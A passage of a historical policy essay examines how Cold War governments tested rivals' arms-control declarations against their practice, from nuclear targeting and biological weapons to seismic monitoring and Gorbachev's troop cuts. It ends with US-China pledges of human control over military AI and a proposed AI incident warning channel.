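| Pre-emptive | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | Military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
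| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The pre-emptive options, much like the Soviet plans for Europe, depended on intelligence that the other side was about to attack. The American options broke no promise, because the United States had never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. American officials had little faith in them. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic forces. Two years later General Leon Johnson told Kennedy that the United States could not avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, whatever it did.

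Some military men have gone too far in denying that cities were targets. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." But the Joint Chiefs' 1961 report listed 199 cities as targets for the bombers and missiles on alert, and 295 for the full force. Dougherty's claim is defensible only if aiming at the factories and railway yards in a city doesn't count as targeting the city. Even that defence is shaky for 1964, when the Joint Staff suggested judging mainly by deaths whether an attack had destroyed Soviet society.

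For Soviet civilians, the choice of targets made less difference than the public argument implied. A 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths at 70 million if the United States attacked both military forces and cities without warning. The Defense Department estimated 55 million deaths from an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level.

### Was the public misled?

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon office that made these calculations, said in 1974 that assured destruction had been a measure of whether the United States had enough weapons, never a targeting doctrine. He had said much the same in June 1968, when he told a Senate subcommittee that targeting policy had not changed since 1961–62 and included separate options for Soviet forces and cities. At the same hearings General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, confirmed that the war plans assigned weapons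 to Soviet forces. A careful reader of the censored transcripts could have worked out that the United States targeted Soviet forces as well as cities.

Another former assistant secretary of defence, also quoted by Leitenberg from 1974, said that officials had learned to speak in public only about deterrence and attacks on cities. Talk of fighting a nuclear war or sparing cities brought too much criticism, he said, so they "run for cover", and he had done so himself. Nixon added to the confusion in 1970, when he asked Congress whether a president should be left with only the option of killing enemy civilians en masse. He had been briefed on the SIOP a year earlier, in his first week in office, and its options included retaliation against military targets outside cities. He may have thought the distinction meaningless because so many civilians would die either way.

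Enthoven's explanation of why McNamara adopted the standard fits the internal documents better, but it doesn't excuse how officials used the standard afterwards. They knew that people misunderstood assured destruction, and the misunderstanding helped them control the budget and avoid an argument about fighting nuclear wars. The misunderstanding has lasted. *Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Trachtenberg, 2023), a polemic in defence of American policy, quotes commentators who still described mutual assured destruction as the basis of American strategy in 2022.

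The gap also persisted because few civilians looked at the plan. Officers at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska wrote it, and they assigned targets to whatever weapons the armed services had bought. Burr reports that Pentagon civilians gained some control over this work only in the mid-1980s and did not review the plan thoroughly until after the Cold War. McNamara could therefore declare one standard while the officers followed another, without anyone having to reconcile the two.

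In March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved secret instructions that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they could not reach him. That autumn, when Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the presidential election, raised the subject, Johnson falsely denied that commanders had this authority. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower, who had approved the original instructions, accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The denial may have weakened deterrence, since a Soviet leader who believed it could have thought that killing the president would prevent retaliation.

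### What Soviet planners could see

There is little sign that Moscow took assured destruction at face value. McNamara wrote in the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a potential first-strike threat. He inferred this from their construction of hardened, widely spaced silos for new missiles. The inference was sensible, because a government has less reason to pay for such silos if it expects its enemy to fire only at cities.

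Public American figures gave Soviet analysts reason to be suspicious even if they never saw the SIOP. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. By his own figures, the alert forces carried more than five times as many weapons as that task required. Much of the surplus was insurance against a Soviet first strike and weapons that failed, but a Soviet planner still had to ask what it could do if the Americans fired first. McNamara's memorandum includes a calculation from that planner's point of view, in which one projected Soviet missile force could have killed fewer than 10 per cent of Americans after an American pre-emptive strike.

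The Soviet reaction was reasonable even though McNamara was not planning a first strike. He had concluded in 1963 that the United States could not acquire the forces for a fully effective one. But Soviet planners could not read the private memorandum that contained his reasoning, while they could observe the number of American missiles.

### Nixon's renunciation and the CIA's toxin

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons matched practice more closely, but Soviet officials doubted it too. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological warfare and confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, including the germs and toxins for use against people kept at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Nixon's decision came before the BWC and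 did not depend on Soviet agreement.

The CIA did not fully comply with Nixon's order. It had long worked with army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland on poisons for covert operations. In 1970 a CIA chemist, Nathan Gordon, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom in an agency laboratory in Washington. The agency found the material in 1975 while investigating its own past, and a Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings on it that September. Gordon testified that he had not told his superiors and had understood Nixon's order as applying to the Defense Department. Richard Helms, the CIA director at the time, said he had ordered the toxins destroyed, but the committee found no written order from him.

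Eleven grams of shellfish toxin could kill thousands of people, so keeping it was more than a clerical mistake, but the breach was very different from Biopreparat. The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat's network of institutes and factories by secret decree and protected it with cover stories. In the American case, a few officials kept the toxin after the president had told the government to get rid of such poisons. The CIA's own staff found it within about five years, and senators questioned those responsible on television. Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before a defector described it to the West, and Soviet officials kept denying it afterward.

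The comparison does not prove there was nothing else to find, because an agency that gives oral orders and keeps poor records can lose track of more than one container. But congressional inquiries, released files and former employees have since revealed much about American biological work, and no good evidence has emerged that the government secretly kept an offensive programme after Nixon's decision.

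### Why Soviet officials doubted it

Nobody had proved to Soviet officials that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. No Soviet inspector watched the destruction of the stockpile, and the Soviet health minister toured the old laboratories in 1972 but left dissatisfied. American scientists continued defensive research at Fort Detrick, where the weapons programme had been based, and the United States kept its chemical weapons. A Soviet official who knew that his own country was using defensive research as a cover would naturally have wondered whether the Americans were doing the same. The Church committee's hearings gave those who already suspected the United States a real violation to cite, although the hearings came several years after Moscow had decided to expand its own programme.

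American intelligence may have encouraged these doubts. From 1959 the FBI and the army ran a sergeant named Joseph Cassidy as a double agent against the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In the 1960s he passed it documents suggesting that American chemists had succeeded with a nerve agent when they had failed. The aim was to waste Soviet chemists' time. The journalist David Wise, who reconstructed the case in 2000 from interviews with Cassidy and others, thought the deception might instead have spurred Soviet work on new nerve agents. The operation is well attested, but its effect on Soviet chemists is conjecture.

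The biological claim is harder to establish. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, wrote in the same year that double agents had also told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. If so, American officials were undermining one of the president's few disarmament measures that needed no Soviet consent. But the account appears to rest more on recollection than on released files. It is also unclear who in Moscow received the message, whether they believed it, and whether it changed any decision.

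There is little Soviet evidence for the claim, since neither the available Politburo papers nor the former Biopreparat scientists mention such a deception. This does not disprove it. The GRU reported to the General Staff, which also ran the biological programme, so a false report could have reached the officers in charge without passing through the Politburo. But those officers already wanted the programme and would have welcomed a report that justified it. The deception may have strengthened their suspicion, but there is no good evidence that it created the suspicion or caused the programme to grow.

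### The plans that East German spies stole

Eastern leaders had much more evidence about NATO's war plans, because the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had agents inside the alliance. One of them, Rainer Rupp, a German official at NATO headquarters, passed on Top Secret documents throughout the 1980s. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* reports that Stasi agents also obtained the 1981 war plan of the US Army's V Corps in West Germany.

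The plan was defensive, and the Stasi officers who wrote a preface to it recognised this. East German and Soviet leaders nevertheless assumed that NATO's defensive plans were a cover for a possible surprise nuclear attack. They said this even in private, so it was probably more than propaganda. However, the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its records in 1990 and kept the surviving files as a kind of trophy collection, so they are better evidence of what the spies obtained than of how leaders used it.

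Some Western officials had expected the spying to help. Heuser (2016), in *Military exercises and the dangers of misunderstandings*, writes that Western intelligence services knew about some of the agents and apparently left them in place so that the East could see that NATO was preparing only to defend itself. They expected Moscow to trust a stolen secret more than a public statement. The evidence for a deliberate policy is thin. Heuser cites a general volume on Cold War planning and quotes a former British official, who said only that officials assumed the other side knew almost immediately what NATO was doing.

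Heuser points out that Western officials did not know who all the agents were, which pages reached Moscow, or what analysts there wrote about them. Even complete copies might not have reassured Soviet leaders. Their main fear was a surprise nuclear strike, and an army corps in West Germany would not have needed to know about one in advance. American missiles and bombers came under the SIOP, which did contain pre-emptive options. Soviet leaders could therefore have accepted the V Corps plan as genuine and still not known whether the United States would strike first.

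Warsaw Pact officers also had reason to distrust a defensive plan. The East German plan of 1983 had a secret offensive version, and a general who had worked under that system could easily suppose that NATO had one too. The spies also reported on NATO's exercises, which confirmed that the alliance expected to use nuclear weapons, though only in response to an invasion.

### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. A February 1983 directive to KGB stations abroad, published by the National Security Archive (2018), warned that the West would probably attack under the guise of manoeuvres or training. Officers were to watch missile depots and communications, which might have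 given real warning, but also blood banks and the activities of church leaders.

The KGB's assumption that an attack would look like an exercise made good intelligence less useful. Stolen papers showing that NATO was holding a training exercise could fit both real training and the deception the KGB expected. This helps explain the different reactions to Able Archer that November. East German military intelligence reported calmly that NATO was training commanders and their staffs in nuclear operations, but some Soviet forces went on alert. Later that month the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell apart from preparations for aggression. He may have been writing for effect, but the same point appeared in the General Staff's confidential journal in February 1984.

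It is less certain that Soviet leaders expected war. Andropov told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, though he said he might be wrong. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Andropov as probably the only general secretary he served under who thought a sudden attack possible. The National Security Archive found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch nuclear weapons during Able Archer. The Wilson Center suggests that the spies had found no conclusive sign of a change in NATO's strategy. The stolen documents may have helped restrain Soviet leaders in this way, even though they had not persuaded anyone that NATO was peaceful.

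American conduct made it harder for Soviet analysts to believe plans that described a defensive alliance. In the spring of 1983, 40 American ships held an exercise in the Pacific that simulated all-out war with Soviet forces, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. According to a declassified American history, the navy had designed such operations to "induce paranoia, and they did".

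A stolen plan can show that a government describes that plan honestly in public, but not whether a smaller group holds another plan or what the leaders would decide in a crisis. Soviet leaders still had enough evidence to be less afraid than they were, since the stolen papers agreed with NATO's public statements and an alliance could hardly have faked so many of them for years. Western governments were also slow to believe a true statement. London and Washington dismissed Moscow's stated fear of a surprise attack as propaganda until March 1984, when British intelligence warned that some Soviet leaders really did fear one.

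## What exposed the gaps, and what made a rival change its mind?

Governments often took even longer to prove that a declaration was false. For each declaration, the table lists the date when another government first had reason to doubt it, the date of strong proof, and the source of that proof. Some dates are matters of judgement, because a vague worry could take years to become a specific suspicion.

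| Declaration | Practice | First suspicion | Proof | Years between | Source of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American deterrence rests on "assured destruction" (1960s) | War plan gave priority to Soviet forces | By 1966 | Testimony in 1968, planning papers by 2018 | 2 to testimony, about 50 to papers | Domestic inquiry, archive |
| United States gives up toxins (1970) | CIA chemist kept some | None specific | 1975 | 5 from the breach | Domestic inquiry |
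| Soviet Union has no biological weapons (1975) | Secret weapons programme | By 1980, after an accident | 1989 and 1992 | 9 to 12 | Defector, admission |
| Meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax | Military institute released it | By 1980 | 1992 and 1994 | 12 to 14 | Admission, field study |
| Soviet Union will not use nuclear weapons first (1982) | Plans to pre-empt a NATO strike | 1982 | 1990–92 | 8 to 10 | Archive, officers' testimony |
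| Krasnoyarsk radar is for tracking satellites | Early-warning radar in a forbidden place | 1983 | 1989 | 6 | Satellite, admission |
| Shikhany display includes every Soviet chemical agent (1987) | Secret work on new nerve agents | 1987 | 1992 | 5 | Insiders' article |
| Soviet equipment totals under the CFE treaty (1990) | Over 6,000 items left out | 1990 | 1991 | Under 1 | Exchanged data, correction |

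The argument over tanks lasted only seven months because both sides were looking at the same list of units. Arguments about the purpose of a radar or a laboratory lasted years, and it took insiders such as Pasechnik to settle those about the biological institutes.

Files can also supply inside knowledge if outsiders can read them. Boll reports that the West did not know about five of the eleven divisions East Germany would have mobilised in a war, although NATO watched few countries more closely. But files often leave out the reasons for a decision. The interviewers whose work Burr and Savranskaya published thought witnesses explained these better, but admitted that memory fades and that people choose what to recall.

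The Soviet admissions came late and mostly confirmed what Washington already believed. American officials had rejected the Soviet account of the radar six years before Shevardnadze did. The admissions probably mattered more to people who had doubted the American charges. The United States exposed the CIA's toxin through its own inquiries, but the Soviet Union had no body that could investigate its armed forces in this way. Even after the Soviet collapse, Russia arrested Mirzayanov for what he had revealed about the nerve agents.

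Good evidence did not always change what a government said it believed. Even after Pasechnik's debriefing, Bush told Gorbachev that he was not sure about the biological programme.

### Yellow rain

In one case the suspicion was probably wrong. On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) to its allies in Southeast Asia. He was speaking to the Berlin Press Association (Tucker, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, 2001). A detailed report to Congress followed in March 1982. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 2008) recounts the administration's claim that Laotian and Vietnamese forces had used the toxins against Hmong resistance fighters and villages in Laos, and against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. If true, this would have violated both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC.

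Refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow material that fell like rain and made people ill. American officials collected samples, and Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota who tested some of them for the government, reported finding toxins. Matthew Meselson and several colleagues then examined the yellow spots and found they were mostly pollen. They argued in *Nature* and *Scientific American* that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in large swarms. Some officials suggested Soviet chemists had mixed pollen into the weapon. But the pollen came from local plants, and the grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them.

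Mirocha answered that this was irrelevant, because the leaves on which he had found toxins did not have the yellow spots (The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*). Another scientist on the government's side said that none of its control samples had contained mycotoxins, which is a fair point. But Mirocha's reply weakens the original charge more than it supports it, because the witnesses had said that the yellow material was the weapon. If the toxin was on leaves without that material, it needed another explanation, and fungi or a laboratory error could have been responsible. British government scientists also tested samples from the region and found no toxins.

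The bee explanation doesn't prove that nobody ever attacked the Hmong with chemicals. The UN's experts reported in 1982 that they could not prove the charge but could not dismiss all the circumstantial evidence either, and the United States has never withdrawn the charge. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, incorrectly says that the United Nations found it false.

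The United States pressed this weak charge about yellow rain in the same years as its correct one about anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Meselson investigated both, as he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain*. He helped discredit the yellow rain charge and, after first finding the Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk plausible, helped confirm the anthrax charge. Scientists who had seen the toxin evidence discredited had some reason to be wary of the anthrax charge too, so the false accusation may have made a real violation easier to deny.

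### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a state is complying with a treaty, and the state declares that it is. Suppose also that compliers make this declaration 95 per cent of the time and violators 90 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but violators in the cases above nearly always claimed to comply.

Among 1,000 states in this position, 600 would comply and 400 would violate. If 570 of the compliers and 360 of the violators declared that they were complying, 570 of the 930 declarations would be true, or about 61 per cent. A declaration would therefore raise the rival's estimate that a state is complying by about one percentage point, from 60 per cent.

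Now suppose the rival searches for violations and finds nothing. A weak search that catches 20 per cent of violators removes 72 of the 360 dishonest states and leaves 288. The estimate rises to 570 out of 858, or about 66 per cent. A strong search that catches 80 per cent leaves only 72, and the estimate rises to 570 out of 642, or about 89 per cent.

This assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. If it raised one for 10 per cent of compliant parties, finding nothing would still be almost as reassuring, at 64 and 88 per cent, but an alarm would be harder to interpret.

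| Chance that the state complies | Weak search (catches 20%) | Strong search (catches 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the declaration | 61% | 61% |
| Search finds nothing, no false alarms possible | 66% | 89% |
| Search finds nothing, 10% false alarms | 64% | 88% |
| Search raises an alarm, 10% false alarms | 44% | 17% |

If the weak search raises an alarm, the rival should consider it roughly as likely to be false as true. The evidence for yellow rain was about this weak. It consisted of leaves, water and refugees' accounts from a war zone that American investigators could rarely enter, and there was an innocent explanation that nobody had checked beforehand.

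Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Seven such searches would all miss a violator about 21 per cent of the time, which makes them together nearly as good as one strong search. But seven photographs of the same roof are not independent, because the roof hides the same things from every camera. This is why years of satellite coverage did little to reassure or alarm anyone about Biopreparat.

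Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. In the example, a search with a 90 per cent chance of detection would raise the estimate to 94 per cent if it found nothing. The agency's figure covers only declared facilities, so it does not apply to the whole country.

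A detailed declaration, such as the Soviet data on tank depots, can also raise the chance that a search succeeds.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet nuclear test moratorium was easier to check than most promises, because underground explosions shake the ground far beyond a country's borders. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, but the Soviet Union extended the moratorium several times and resumed testing only in February 1987.

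Small explosions are harder to detect from a distance, and American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement, described it in similar terms when he accepted a physicists' award for it (Cochran, 1987, in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

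That July, American scientists set up about a dozen seismic devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times called the installation the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The invitation was some evidence of good faith, because Soviet governments had refused for decades to let inspectors near such sites, and a government planning a secret test there would have been unwise to let foreigners put instruments around it.

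The stations could not confirm the whole moratorium, because it had begun eleven months before the first station was installed and the Soviet Union had another test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. On 1 August 1986 the ground shook near that site, in an area with few earthquakes. Smith's *Geosciences*, a short review of recent research, says that recordings from the region failed to settle what had happened, but that recordings from distant stations showed it was an earthquake. Like yellow rain, the tremor looked suspicious but had an innocent explanation. This time, though, seismologists understood how earthquakes and explosions differ, and had recordings from many places to help tell them apart.

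In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to see how well the stations picked them up. They were measuring the chance that a search would catch a violation, which had to be assumed in the example above.

The project was also useful in a dispute over an existing treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. They estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic signal, but the rock beneath Kazakhstan carries these signals better than the rock beneath Nevada, so an analyst who used the Nevada scale would overestimate the size of a Soviet explosion. Measurements inside the Soviet Union helped correct this error, so they could clear the Soviet Union of a violation as well as expose one.

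The Reagan administration did not join the moratorium, partly because it doubted Soviet compliance and partly because it wanted to keep testing American weapons. In their account of the official talks on test limits from 1982 to 1990, van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a ban of presenting ordinary uncertainty in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. Motives are hard to prove, but better seismometers could not have persuaded someone who wanted to test anyway. The talks still produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Measurement could settle the narrower question of whether the other side was keeping to the limit.

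### The cuts that Gorbachev announced in 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. The cuts did not depend on NATO doing the same (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session*, 1988). He promised to withdraw 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks and six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, Soviet forces would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The remaining forces would take up a clearly defensive posture.

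American intelligence analysts had not expected this. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) reproduces an estimate from the previous month, in which analysts judged that Moscow would prefer to trade reductions with NATO. They allowed for a small unilateral gesture, such as taking some troops out of Hungary, but warned that the Soviet Union might present a reorganisation of its forces as a cut. As Gorbachev was speaking, Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's head of Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee in a closed session. He said that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy". The office had had trouble getting a hearing for a prediction of 50,000 to 60,000.

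The new Bush administration doubted that the speech meant much. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, found "little of military significance" in it, according to *At Cold War's End*, CIA historian Fischer's introduction to the declassified estimates. A national estimate in April 1989 recorded an open disagreement among analysts. Some thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space before the Soviet Union returned to competing with the West, while others thought he had changed his idea of Soviet interests.

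Analysts could not observe which of these was true, but they could watch the tanks leave. The Soviet general staff said within weeks that foreign observers and journalists could attend the withdrawals, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 25 April, 31 tanks left a base in southern Hungary. Another 54 tanks and 600 soldiers followed from Sarbogard, with a parade and an army band (Los Angeles Times' *54 Soviet Tanks, 600 Troops Pulled Out of Hungary*). Such a ceremony shows that some tanks have left one base, but not how many remain or where the departing tanks are going. In August a congressional delegation travelled to East Germany and the Soviet Union to examine the reductions for itself (House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions*, 1989).

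The intelligence agencies kept a running count. The figures below come from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) and its memorandum *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990).

| Reduction due by the end of 1990 | Promised | Assessed by September 1989 | Assessed by January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks leaving Eastern Europe | 5,300 | Up to 2,800 | 2,600–2,775 |
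| Tanks cut, Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 | 1,600 | 3,260 |
| Artillery cut, Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 | 1,400 | 2,120 |
| Combat aircraft cut, Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | 530 | 580 |

The first promise, which the Soviet government had raised by 300 tanks to include forces in Poland, was on schedule. The wider cut in tanks was behind schedule, partly because many of the tanks leaving Eastern Europe stayed within the zone. They went to units in the western Soviet Union, where they replaced older models.

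This contradicted what several Soviet officials had said. In January 1989 Marshal Akhromeev had announced that all 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe would be destroyed. Two days later Gorbachev said half of the 10,000 would be destroyed and the rest converted to civilian use. In May the chief of the General Staff reserved the right to keep them, and in July the defence minister said some were being used to re-equip units at home. Soviet forces in Eastern Europe also kept most of the departing divisions' artillery, and many of the remaining artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24.

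The National Intelligence Council compared the movements with Gorbachev's original speech and concluded that the withdrawal was real, though a suspicious analyst could have called all this cheating. It thought that most of what the Soviet army was doing made military sense and would have surprised nobody if officials had not added promises after the speech. It also reasoned that Gorbachev wanted a treaty on conventional forces and would not risk it for a small advantage that the West would quickly discover.

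Before the cuts, American analysts thought the Warsaw Pact would need 14 to 21 days to prepare an attack by three fronts, the Soviet term for groups of armies. They expected it to need 35 to 45 days once the cuts were complete. For a larger attack with four fronts in the first wave, their estimate rose from 28–35 days to 40–50. The analysts made these estimates in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, so the change came from the military reductions, including smaller ones by Moscow's allies. By April 1990 communist governments had collapsed across Eastern Europe, and the National Intelligence Council judged that this had an even greater effect than the cuts. Soviet planners could no longer count on Polish or Czechoslovak troops, or on using those countries' railways.

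The estimates changed without anyone having to settle what Gorbachev really wanted. An army with half its tanks gone from Eastern Europe would need longer to prepare an attack, whether Gorbachev was a reformer or was waiting for a better moment. He could have sent the tanks back, but satellites would probably have seen them coming, giving NATO time to respond.

Savranskaya and Blanton think Washington was too slow. They argue that the Soviet documents show Gorbachev was ready for deep nuclear cuts at once, and that Bush's caution lost at least a year. Their case is strong on nuclear weapons, because the treaty under negotiation provided for inspections, so the United States could sign it without trusting Gorbachev. It is weaker on conventional forces, where analysts had only a speech to go on in December 1988 and those who waited nine months had a count of tanks. Some of the reluctance was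 not about evidence. Senior Italian officials complained that a public which felt less threatened would be less willing to pay for defence, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

While Gorbachev kept this promise, he was also hiding the true scale of Soviet military spending. He had told the Politburo in November 1988 that if the Soviet Union revealed it, the new foreign policy would "go to hell". After the speech he again opposed publishing the figures, because they would spoil the speech's effect. An American who learned of this secrecy might have wrongly taken it as a sign that the cuts were a fraud.

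### Cases that never reach the record

The sample is biased towards gaps that somebody found, so the delays in the first table are probably shorter than the true average. If half of all violations were discovered within fifteen years and the other half never were, a historian working from the known cases would conclude that all violations are discovered within fifteen years.

Baker gives some reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. States want such weapons for deterrence and prestige, so they have a motive to reveal them, and new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. The first reason doesn't apply to a programme like Biopreparat, since revealing it would have meant admitting a breach of the convention. The second depends on a change of leadership, which may not come.

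Promises that states kept are not necessarily rare, but they are also hard to find in the literature because few people write books about them. Baker counts only one accusation of serious secret cheating by a government under the three American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties with extensive inspections. It concerned a Russian missile and came 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect. These treaties may have been unusually easy to keep, or the inspections may have deterred cheating. Either way, choosing cases because they went wrong gives no estimate of how often declarations are false.

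The evidence is uneven between countries too. Researchers could read East German files because East Germany ceased to exist, and they could interview Soviet generals because the Soviet state was collapsing. If the Soviet state had survived, the no-first-use plans and much of the biological programme might still be only suspected. American secrets usually come out through hearings, lawsuits and declassification requests, but those have limits. When Burr and Savranskaya wrote in 2009, the Pentagon was still withholding the total number of targets in a war plan from the early 1960s.

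## How much can a rival read into a pledge of human control over military AI?

No government has opened its archives on military AI, so a rival has to judge human-control pledges by their wording and by what each side does afterward. The main pledges so far come from the United States and China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding that covered military decisions in general. China does not mention this understanding in its accounts of the meeting.

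### What each government has declared

The 2024 statement covers one decision about one class of weapon. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) sees an echo of it in Beijing's account of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, which affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The later wording is broader and vaguer because it does not mention weapons.

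The September visit also produced a dialogue and a plan for a warning channel. On 20 September, a few days before Xi met Trump, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. American officials kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing had accepted by the end of the visit. The two governments then published separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

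| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue, "established" | AI Dialogue, agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Human control, November | People involved in any military decision, no autonomy for major actions | AI always under human control, no mention of military decisions |

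Most of the differences between the September texts are trivial, but the name used for AI is a useful test of how far one side's account can be trusted. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text that followed within a day used "AI" for both the dialogue and the channel. The name has no military importance, but the American account of a joint agreement went further than anything Beijing was willing to write itself.

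Something similar may have happened in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent described the result to CNBC the next day. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

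The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump accepted this advice. It does report that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report what they had settled. A longer version that Xinhua issued within the hour adds Trump's call for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but neither version mentions military decisions.

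China has therefore endorsed human control of AI in general, but its published accounts of the meeting do not confirm Bessent's version. The omission is weak evidence that Xi disagreed, since governments leave things out of such accounts for many reasons. But without that confirmation, Bessent's words bind China no more than the American definition of a "heavy" missile bound the Soviet Union. Bessent was also addressing a domestic audience when he presented the understanding on television as one of the trip's major achievements.

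It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when the first meeting would be, and the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026)). In a November speech, Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue and the two countries were setting up the warning channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On 24 November a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin, accompanying Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still listed the next session as due that month. The two sides could have met in the last week of November, or met without announcing it.

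### A channel without a threshold

Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel come with no enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Bessent's stated aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Helsinki agreement of 1975 had the same aim and, despite its loopholes, set a threshold for notification. By contrast, no published text defines which AI incidents require a warning, so a government that kept quiet about an accident would not be breaking any rule known to outsiders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

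Some people on the Chinese side see the problem. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It called for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk, and then on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

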